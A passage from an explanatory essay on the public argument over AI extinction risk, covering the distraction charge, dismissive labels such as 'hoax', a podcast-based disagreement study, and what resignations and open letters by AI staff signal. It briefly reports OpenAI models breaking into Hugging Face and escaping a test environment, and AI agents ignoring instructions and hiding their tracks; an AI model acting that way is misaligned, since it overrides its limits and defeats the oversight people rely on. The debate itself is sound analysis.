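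The order of events fits the charge, but companies that wanted fewer rules of any kind were also lobbying, and their pressure could explain the retreat even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Kayser-Bril compares the warnings to Elon Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system that he says Musk used to undermine plans for high-speed rail in California. The comparison shows that a distant prospect can be used to delay action, but it doesn't show that the warnings about extinction had that effect.

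AlgorithmWatch also gives an example of influence in Washington. Open Philanthropy's fellowship program placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the program had access to a powerful office, but showing that the fellow distracted Heinrich from present harms would require knowing what he would have worked on otherwise.

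The best example in the critics' favor is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international and national processes were better suited to problems like bias. That division is reasonable only if those other processes get enough attention.

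Elsewhere, politicians seem to have kept present harms in view. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside more speculative dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections, though bills are much easier to introduce than to pass. Britain's House of Lords even adopted the distraction argument, so it had at least noticed the danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the House's view that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

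### Shared rules and limited budgets

Many safety advocates reply that nobody has to choose between present harms and future risks. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay from the safety side, says that both camps should form a coalition because they face the same opponents, a few powerful AI companies. Some of their demands already overlap. The signatories of the pause letter, like Gebru and her co-authors, wanted watermarks and wanted developers to answer for the harm their systems do. A law requiring developers to document how they trained a model would help both auditors looking for bias and those looking for dangerous abilities.

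Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to develop like a normal technology, wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He said that since Biden's order the two coalitions had often benefited from each other, despite their reluctance to cooperate. His concession is more credible because he remains sceptical of the warnings themselves.

The philosopher Huw Price defends attention to both kinds of risk on different grounds. His paper *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms apply this principle when they examine many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

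Price concedes that time and money are finite, but his principle does not determine how to divide them. An emergency room that takes every chest pain seriously still has a limited number of beds. Even if a danger is large, a particular research grant or law may not reduce it.

Loi and colleagues think the two camps can't share a budget fairly as long as one of them reasons from longtermism, which they describe as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. If a trillion people might live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves a thousand lives on average. Almost no measure against biased software could match that, and the calculation has no place for rights that can't be traded away. They also suggest that present harms can gradually lead to catastrophe, if human rights violations erode democracy and societies lose the ability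 to act together.

This is a serious objection to arithmetic with tiny probabilities, but many warnings about AI don't depend on such arithmetic. Even a 10 percent chance of extinction, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, means an expected 800 million deaths among people alive now. Someone who accepts that figure has reason to spend a great deal on preventing extinction, while someone who thinks the chance is close to zero will regard most of that spending as wasted. The dispute over distraction is therefore largely about how likely extinction is, and counting articles or grants can't settle that.

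A choice is harder to avoid when the camps want different rules. A law that covers only models costing more than $100 million to train does nothing about a small program that screens job applicants, and Newsom cited the neglect of smaller models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. He signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems that same year, so legislators were able to address both subjects in one session. Enforcement staff may be scarcer than legislative time. If an agency assigns 15 of its 20 investigators to the largest AI companies, it has five left for every employer, landlord and police department that uses the technology.

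## Dismissal by label, motive and diagnosis

Critics who call a warning a sales pitch or a distraction are making a claim about its effects, which someone can check. But in much of the public argument over AI, critics just call the warning science fiction or a hoax, or explain what sort of person would believe it, without addressing whether it is true.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects both the arguments and the name-calling in the debate over AI risk, and sorts 35 objections into six groups. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was cataloging views he opposes, since he thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever.

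| Group | Objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far away |
| Technical | 13 | We can always turn it off |
| AI safety | 5 | Safety work can't be done today |
| Ethical | 4 | Let the smarter beings win |
| Biased | 6 | AI safety researchers don't write code |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent problems |

Most of these are objections, because they dispute something that the warning or the proposed remedy depends on. For instance, there would be much less to fear if operators could always turn off a dangerous AI. The "biased" group mixes objections with points about the people giving the warning. Whether safety researchers write code is a point about the people, but the claim that most AI researchers are not worried would be some evidence against the warning if it were true.

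In his introduction, Yampolskiy quotes dozens of dismissive labels, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid", "technopanic" and "nerd Apocalypse", but does not sort them. Together with the attacks of 2026, they fall into about six ways of rejecting a warning without answering it: treating it as science fiction, religion, a psychological state, an ideology, a political plot or a moral panic.

### What the labels can prove

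In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng writes that scenarios in which AI decides to take over are "based less on science than science fiction". A resemblance to fiction proves very little, since novelists wrote about trips to the moon, which later happened, and about time machines, which nobody has built. It is a good reason to distrust gut feelings, because a story people have seen in films is easy to imagine and may seem likelier than it is, but it doesn't weaken arguments that don't rest on gut feelings.

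The comparison with religion is just as common. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Yann LeCun said in 2023 that "AI doomism" was becoming hard to distinguish from an apocalyptic religion, with prophecies about an all-powerful entity "that doesn't actually exist". The people he was attacking agree that it doesn't exist, but they worry that companies are trying to build it. The comparison would have some merit if they ignored failed predictions, as members of doomsday sects often do, and anyone can check this person by person. The *AI 2027* group has published the changes to its predicted dates, which counts against the comparison in its case.

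In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, offers a psychological diagnosis of the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. He thinks they had worried about rogue AI for so long that they could not help seeing their fears confirmed once anything seemed possible, and that this also made them, in their own minds, potential saviors of humanity. This may well be true of some people, and it would be a reason to discount their confidence, but a person who wants to save the world may still have noticed a real danger. The diagnosis also doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career building neural networks and had to give up a more comfortable opinion when he began to warn about them.

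Other critics blame an ideology. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the race to build human-level AI to these ideas. The acronym is useful for intellectual history, but it covers both people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to kill everyone, so it can't show which of them is right. In Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the media, criticizes a narrower group, effective altruist institutes, which she says claim to be "the superior few" who can save everyone else. People's agreement is weaker evidence when they share an ideology or funders, just as it is when they share an employer, but this doesn't weaken the agreement of Turing, Wiener and Good, who all died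 before effective altruism existed.

The newest of these labels is that of a political plot. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks has blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September 2026, Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the latest wave of warnings was a "psyop", a coordinated manipulation, linked to the coming elections and to the threat from open-source AI. Documents showing coordination would support this claim. Timing alone is weak evidence, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July and frightened people would have spoken up whether or not an election was near. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, are also unlikely to have joined a plot by former Biden officials.

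### Panic and commitment

A moral panic is a wave of public fear out of proportion to the threat, and a technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology. According to the technopanic thesis, people have panicked over one invention after another, the fears mostly came to little, and the fear of AI will probably go the same way. This is a real argument from past cases, but it depends on which cases are counted. Fears about bicycles and comic books now look foolish, but alarm about asbestos and leaded gasoline was justified and came late. To use the thesis as evidence, someone would have to collect past alarms without knowing how they turned out and then count how many were justified.

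Weiss-Blatt's spring 2023 Techdirt article is a lively argument that AI doom is a panic, but much of it is dismissal. She points out that the Musk Foundation supplied 3.5 million of the 4 million euros in the Future of Life Institute's 2021 budget, and she calls the warnings "Panic-as-a-Business". Her criteria for an "AI doomer" include making up fake scenarios, having no evidence and watching too much science fiction, so anyone who accepts them has agreed that doomers are wrong before hearing what they think.

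She also makes two objections that deserve an answer. The first is that the 2023 pause letter gave no evidence that large language models posed an unprecedented risk to human existence. That was a fair complaint about a short text that relied heavily on rhetorical questions, though *Superintelligence* and other books had set out the argument at length. The second, which the policy analyst Adam Thierer also makes, is that people who want strict controls on AI rarely explain how the controls would work or what their downsides would be. A pause might delay a new medicine, for example, which would matter even if the danger were real.

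Ng's letter is more restrained. He lists incentives for spreading fear, mostly commercial ones, and then describes "commitment and consistency bias", the tendency to stick to what one has already said. Someone makes a mild remark about AI's dangers, gets attention and praise, makes a stronger one, and after a few such steps feels obliged to keep going. Ng says he has seen people become more alarmist in this way, but he doesn't name or count them. Researchers could test the idea by tracking what particular people have said over the years. They would have to track sceptics too, because someone who has called the danger overblown for ten years has also made a commitment.

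Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and writes that he therefore prefers to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. His point about open source is a serious objection. The commitment bias is at most a reason to take a speaker's growing certainty less seriously when no new evidence accompanies it.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

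If the warnings came mainly from psychology or ideology, one might expect people who argue about them to disagree mainly over values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, examines where optimists and pessimists disagree.

The study used transcripts of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, from April 2018 to March 2026. The show consists of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke down each guest's remarks about AI's effects into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third, GPT-4.1, settled the differences. The models labeled every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. Of the 1,943 conclusions this produced, about three quarters depended on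 at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models filled in.

For three topics, the researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions made 9,182 pairs. The models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, the models looked for the premises that clashed and identified the "root" disagreements, which would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

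| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in real disagreement | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots about cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Roots about forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Roots about present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Roots about values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% of all clashing premises, not only roots |

The remaining roots in the debates about existential risk and jobs were about definitions. On existential risk, nearly two thirds of the roots were about what causes what or what will happen. Forecasts made up 10.7 percent of the premises in the paired arguments but 25.7 percent of the roots. Values made up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises. They mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where people disagree about whether affection for a machine counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too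 small to rule out chance.

Yampolskiy and LeCun, who both appeared on the show, agree that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects many good AI systems to contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and says that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. Calling Yampolskiy a cultist or LeCun a shill would not address any of these arguments.

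The study covers the guests of one podcast rather than the public. Most of the paired speakers never talked to each other, so nobody knows which disagreements a conversation would have cleared up. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them. That supports the extraction more than the later judgments about which disagreements are root disagreements. Because the method extracts reasons, a guest who only called the other side a cult would hardly show up in the data, so the study can't show how common dismissal is.

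### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, considered whether someone might deliberately spread doubt about superintelligence. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, whose purpose is to understand the subject better, from politicized scepticism, which has some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation or protecting research funds. The same statement can serve both purposes. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

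His model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s argued that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled and that governments should therefore wait. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with climate change. Scientific American's *What Can Be Done about Pseudoskepticism?* describes a related trick. When cigarettes were starting house fires, chemical and tobacco companies helped set up a group called Citizens for Fire Safety. The tobacco industry also promoted flame retardants in furniture, which drew attention away from the cigarettes.

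According to GCRI's *October Newsletter*, Baum found only small hints of such tactics in the debate over superintelligence, but saw potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect. At the time, sceptics were not running advertising campaigns and seldom attacked the people they disagreed with. One sceptic quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump and later apologized for it.

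The comparison with tobacco holds in several ways. Companies stand to lose a great deal of money if governments restrict AI, and they only have to keep its risks in doubt to prevent restrictions. Many of the people who understand the technology best also work for those companies. Baum compared this to having tobacco growers study whether tobacco causes cancer.

The comparison with tobacco companies and climate change deniers fails because the evidence is different. By the time tobacco companies were paying to spread doubt, researchers had compared large numbers of smokers and non-smokers and counted the deaths. Climate scientists have temperature records and well-tested physics. Nobody has comparable measurements for extinction by AI, so a person who doubts it is disputing a forecast. The comparison works better for someone who denies things that have already happened, such as OpenAI's models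 breaking into Hugging Face.

AI companies also differ from tobacco firms, which united against the warnings about smoking. The heads of several leading AI companies are among those giving the warnings about AI. Baum foresaw this too, and suggested that a company might express concern to look responsible. A person can also honestly accept the warnings about tobacco and reject those about AI. Michael Shermer, who wrote the *Scientific American* column against manufactured doubt, told Yudkowsky in 2023 that lightning and bee stings were far more likely to kill him than AI. Nobody had to pay Shermer to make this objection, but it is a poor one, since death statistics can't measure the risk of an event that has never happened.

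### The "hoax"

Regulation became a serious prospect on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown in AI. The next day, Donald Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that he nevertheless did not oppose some guardrails.

On Monday Trump was much harsher. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes a post in which he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. In another, he called himself the "Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) counts six posts that day. Trump compared the fear of AI to the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his links to Russia, called AI's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little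 angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax." Headlines presented the two men as allies, but Huang was more careful. He said that people should take whistleblowers seriously, praised Jacob Coxon's "great courage", and said that AI companies should pause if they felt out of control. He also rejected predictions that the world will end as "not grounded in science". To make this a complete objection, he would have to say what a scientific forecast would look like and why the existing ones fall short.

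"Hoax" is stronger than "mistake" because it means somebody made the danger up. Trump offered no evidence of that, and OpenAI's early emails suggest its founders believed in the danger. His one substantive point was that a slowdown would benefit China, but this is an objection to slowing down, and it could be right even if AI were extremely dangerous.

Republicans largely supported Trump. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had warned of "unprecedented risks" that same Monday. *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* (Walker, 2026) cites technology experts who don't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, which responds to Trump's policy but leaves open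 whether the danger exists. The most direct answer was already in Amodei's essay, which had cited the attack on Hugging Face and warned that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The attack was not a hoax, and although the forecast might be wrong, Trump didn't say why.

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump announced an accord with the heads of AI companies that included internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is hard to reconcile with his use of the word "hoax". When a reporter began to challenge him about the word, he ended the press session, according to Wilkins's *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (2026).

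In November Trump told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, according to the Reuters report *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided that they did not let China get far ahead. This was milder than the posts but close to what he had said in Ireland the day before them, so he may have been returning to his earlier position more than changing his mind. Calling the risks manageable also implies that they are not a hoax, and it gives opponents a claim they can dispute by asking who would manage the risks and how.

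The episode fits Baum's expectation that politicized doubt would grow once regulation was a serious prospect. But it looks quite different from the tobacco campaign, in which companies used front groups and paid experts to make the science seem uncertain. Trump spoke in his own name and said there was no uncertainty.

### The same moves against sceptics

People who warn about AI also dismiss their critics. Yampolskiy compares conflicts of interest in the AI industry to those of tobacco and oil companies, and quotes Upton Sinclair's line that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He describes many commentators as ignorant of the literature. He also suggests that people who doubt one area of science, such as the theory of evolution, are more likely to doubt AI risk. But he adds that sceptics are "very smart, ethical human beings".

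Yampolskiy's treatment of expertise makes it hard for sceptics to qualify as experts. He discounts psychologists and web developers because they don't work on AI, and AI researchers because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. That leaves AI safety researchers, most of whom chose the field because they were already worried. The distinction between the two kinds of expertise is reasonable, but when sceptics complain that safety researchers don't write code, he classifies the complaint as bias.

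Yampolskiy also borrows from the definition of climate change denial, defining "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. His evidence for a consensus is mainly open letters and new research centers. Katja Grace's 2023 survey gave an alarming result, but it showed that AI researchers were divided. Yampolskiy partly recognizes the problem, because he reserves "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems and accepts "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker.

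In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". For example, they file the view that superintelligence is too far off to worry about under "Crux of Time Illusion". The scheme has no category for a correct objection. They attribute the lack of urgency to a lack of education. They also promise in the introduction to reveal the critics' motivations, but later write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

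Both surveys also address the substance of objections. They answer the claim that superintelligence is centuries away by arguing that safety methods might take even longer to develop and that the forecast might be wrong. LeCun or Ng could dispute either point, but they would struggle to rebut the charge that they are in denial, because denying it would seem to confirm it.

### A test for replies

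A reader can sort most of these replies by whether they would apply equally if the warning were true. If AI were about to escape human control, the prospect would still sound like a film, some of the people warning about it would still enjoy the attention, and effective altruists would still have paid for some of the research. Those remarks therefore don't help a reader judge whether the warning is true. LeCun's claim that capabilities will grow slowly enough for engineers to keep up is different, because it would probably be false if the warning were true.

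The test works in the other direction too, for replies to people who say that AI is safe.

| Reply | Would it apply equally if the other side were right? |
|---|---|
| To a warning: "This is science fiction" | Yes |
| To a warning: "Your funders are effective altruists" | Yes, though it means fewer independent witnesses |
| To a warning: "You never admit it when a prediction fails" | Less often, so it is weak evidence |
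| To a warning: "AI will improve gradually, and engineers will fix each fault" | No |
| To reassurance: "You sell chips" | Yes, though it makes the speaker's word worth less |
| To reassurance: "You are in denial" | Yes |
| To reassurance: "AI agents have already ignored instructions and hidden their tracks" | Less often, so it is some evidence |

The tone of a reply doesn't affect whether it is useful. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about missing evidence is useful despite the insults around it, and a polite diagnosis of somebody's cognitive biases may be useless.

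The test needs adjusting when the dispute is about what to do, since someone could accept all of Amodei's warning and still believe that a slowdown would let China take the lead. For a proposal, the test is whether the reply would apply equally if the proposal were a good one. By that standard, Trump's argument about China is relevant, whether or not it is correct, but the label "hoax" is not.

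## What speaking out costs researchers and executives

People who speak out about AI risk mockery. Some have also given up a job, company shares or their reputation in the industry, and listeners who cannot check a warning themselves often consider what the speaker gave up to make it.

### When a cost makes a statement credible

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of costly signals in a 1973 paper about hiring. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree can reveal ability, even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that less able people would find it too hard to be worth earning. Costly signals are informative because they deter people who would fake a quality more than people who have it.

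A public warning can work in a similar way. Let *c* be what the speaker loses by giving it, *s* what being heard is worth to someone who sincerely fears the danger, and *f* what a pretender would gain in fame, fees and job offers. The warning separates the two kinds of speaker when

*f* < *c* < *s*.

If speaking out means losing $1 million in shares, someone sincere who values being heard at $3 million will do it, but someone feigning concern who expects to gain only $200,000 will not. If a book contract and a well-paid job at a campaign group raise the second person's gain to $1.5 million, both will speak, and losing the shares is then little evidence of sincerity.

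Speaking out despite an expected loss is evidence of sincerity, even if the loss never comes. It isn't evidence of accuracy, since people have given away their savings to join doomsday sects. If *c* is larger than *s*, even sincere people keep quiet. A company that punishes critics severely therefore makes the few who speak more credible, but it also makes silence a poor sign that everyone else is unworried.

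### Two departures from Google

In November 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and wrote that if the company refused, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, told staff that the paper left out relevant work.

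About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologized for the distrust the episode had caused. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Gebru opened her own research institute that December with $3.7 million from foundations. The dispute also made the paper far more famous. Gebru lost her job over a paper on bias, energy use and misleading text, so people who warn of extinction are not the only ones who have suffered for speaking out.

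Geoffrey Hinton had much less to lose. When he left Google in May 2023, he was 75 and had sold it his start-up for $44 million ten years earlier. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton left so that he could speak freely, and that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton added that Google had acted responsibly. His departure is still fairly good evidence of sincerity, because a rich and celebrated man near the end of his career had little to gain by pretending. Speaking out also meant admitting to *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the usual excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

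### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned within days of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both men had good alternatives, as Leike joined Anthropic later that month and Sutskever announced his own new AI company in June.

That same month, the news site Vox reported why most people who left OpenAI said so little. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Such an agreement makes *c* very large for the people who know most about a company.

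Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had refused to sign when he left that spring. He estimated that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth, and *The New York Times* put their value at about $1.7 million. After the reports, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox, however, then published company documents with his signature that contained similar powers. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreement, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal remains one of the clearest costly signals in the debate because he expected to lose the shares.

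In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out a gap in the law. Whistleblower protection mostly covers people who report something illegal, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies for four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
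- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff criticize openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

The last of these is the hardest to grant, because an employee and a company will often disagree about whether the other channels have failed. California's 2025 law made part of the letter legally binding, but it protects only employees who report certain severe dangers.

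### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

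The rest of Coxon's seven posts were more precise than that line. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, but he never called it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he wrote of his two employers that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested that a remedy might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also claimed that many executives softened their language for the press and admitted their fear in private.

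Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports Coxon's account of what he gave up by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so those shares could have been valuable. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he would not be moving to another AI company as Leike did. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

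However, he still owns shares in OpenAI, though his stake is smaller than it was. He could profit if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, but he will probably lose money if it leads to the ban he proposed. A loss seems more likely, given that he was accusing OpenAI of recklessness.

In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that as the race continued, people under pressure would start to "skip steps in the oversight process". His posts were closer to conscientious objection than to whistleblowing, which usually means exposing hidden wrongdoing, though headlines called him a whistleblower. He mostly disclosed what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm or deny.

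Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, agreed in a personal capacity and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for extreme caution.

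Hubinger kept his job, so he seems to have sacrificed less by replying than Coxon did by resigning, but part of his reply was still awkward for his employer. Courts give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, and a similar rule is useful here. While "AI could kill everyone" might impress an investor, "We have no plan for controlling it" undermines Anthropic on safety, the one thing it advertises more than its rivals do, and Hubinger wrote it weeks before a share sale.

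### The company's answer and the critics'

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. Anthropic later said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks". A spokesperson pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and to its policy on when to slow down, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. None of this contradicts Coxon's claim that the safeguards were inadequate, since even the strongest in the industry may still be inadequate.

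Dario Amodei went further than his press office, telling CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, compares the two men's texts and finds that they agreed on the problem but not the solution, because Coxon raised the idea of a temporary ban while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

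Some critics questioned whether Coxon's statements were useful. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained of yet another post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Axios took the warnings seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Both complaints are fair, because the seven posts show that well-informed people are frightened but give readers little basis for judging whether they are right. Cal Newport was more disturbed by the colleagues than by Coxon. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he treats the staff's agreement as something close to a threat. That is a reasonable reaction to people who put the odds of killing everyone above 10 percent and continue to come to work. Newport is criticizing their conduct, and his criticism has more force if their estimate is right.

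Other critics went after Coxon himself. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mocked him in its headline but granted that he would not profit if Anthropic's valuation rose. In late September the news site Pirate Wires reported, citing unnamed sources, that his interviews had been booked by DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent safety advocates. Coxon had said he was not working with any third party. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted the claim on a conservative forum, and Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, repeated it on RedState.

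If the report is true, it is a reason to doubt that Coxon was candid about who helped him. It has little bearing on the signal from the forfeited shares, since a publicist cannot give them back, and no bearing on whether Hubinger meant what he wrote. The same goes for the timing. According to the blog post, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, so he had briefed the newspaper in advance, as people with an announcement usually do.

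### Why this resignation traveled

By September 13 Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had drawn about a million views. All three said similar things, and Leike was much more senior than Coxon.

The blog post credits the replies, arguing that a resignation is only one person's claim until the head of alignment endorses it with a number attached, which makes it a disclosure. Lichtenberg gives more weight to the audience, because many people were already angry with the industry. Hardly anyone objected to data centers when Hinton left Google, but by the summer of 2026 more than 70 percent of Americans opposed having one nearby. Either explanation fits, and four or five resignations are too few to distinguish between them.

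Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so Coxon's enormous audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma. The sacrifice and the colleagues' replies are much better reasons.

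### Safety in numbers

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies spoke out in a way that required less personal sacrifice. In an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them (Nolan says more than 1,300) asked the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter came after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment.

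Signing a letter is safer when more people sign it. If a company were willing to dismiss ten signatories, each person's risk of dismissal would be 77 percent with 13 signatories and less than 1 percent with 1,100. In practice the company would probably dismiss nobody, because it could not replace so many scarce specialists. Senior signatories lower the risk further, since a manager can hardly punish a junior researcher for agreeing with the chief scientist.

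The first signatures are difficult to get. If everyone will sign only after 200 others have, nobody signs, even when they all agree with the text. Organizers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough. Once people see how many colleagues share an opinion they had kept to themselves, others may follow quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the response to Coxon as such a "preference cascade".

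OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much influence employees can have when they act together. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and within days Altman was back. It is hard to infer the employees' motives from their letter. Many admired Altman, many had shares they were about to sell at a high price, and by the end refusing to sign would have taken courage.

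Signing the July letter required almost no sacrifice, so the letter is good evidence of how widely the worry had spread inside the companies but weaker evidence of how strongly the signatories felt. It was also easier for executives to join because the signatories were asking the government to act, and the letter did not require their own employers to stop anything.

### Executives who warn and build

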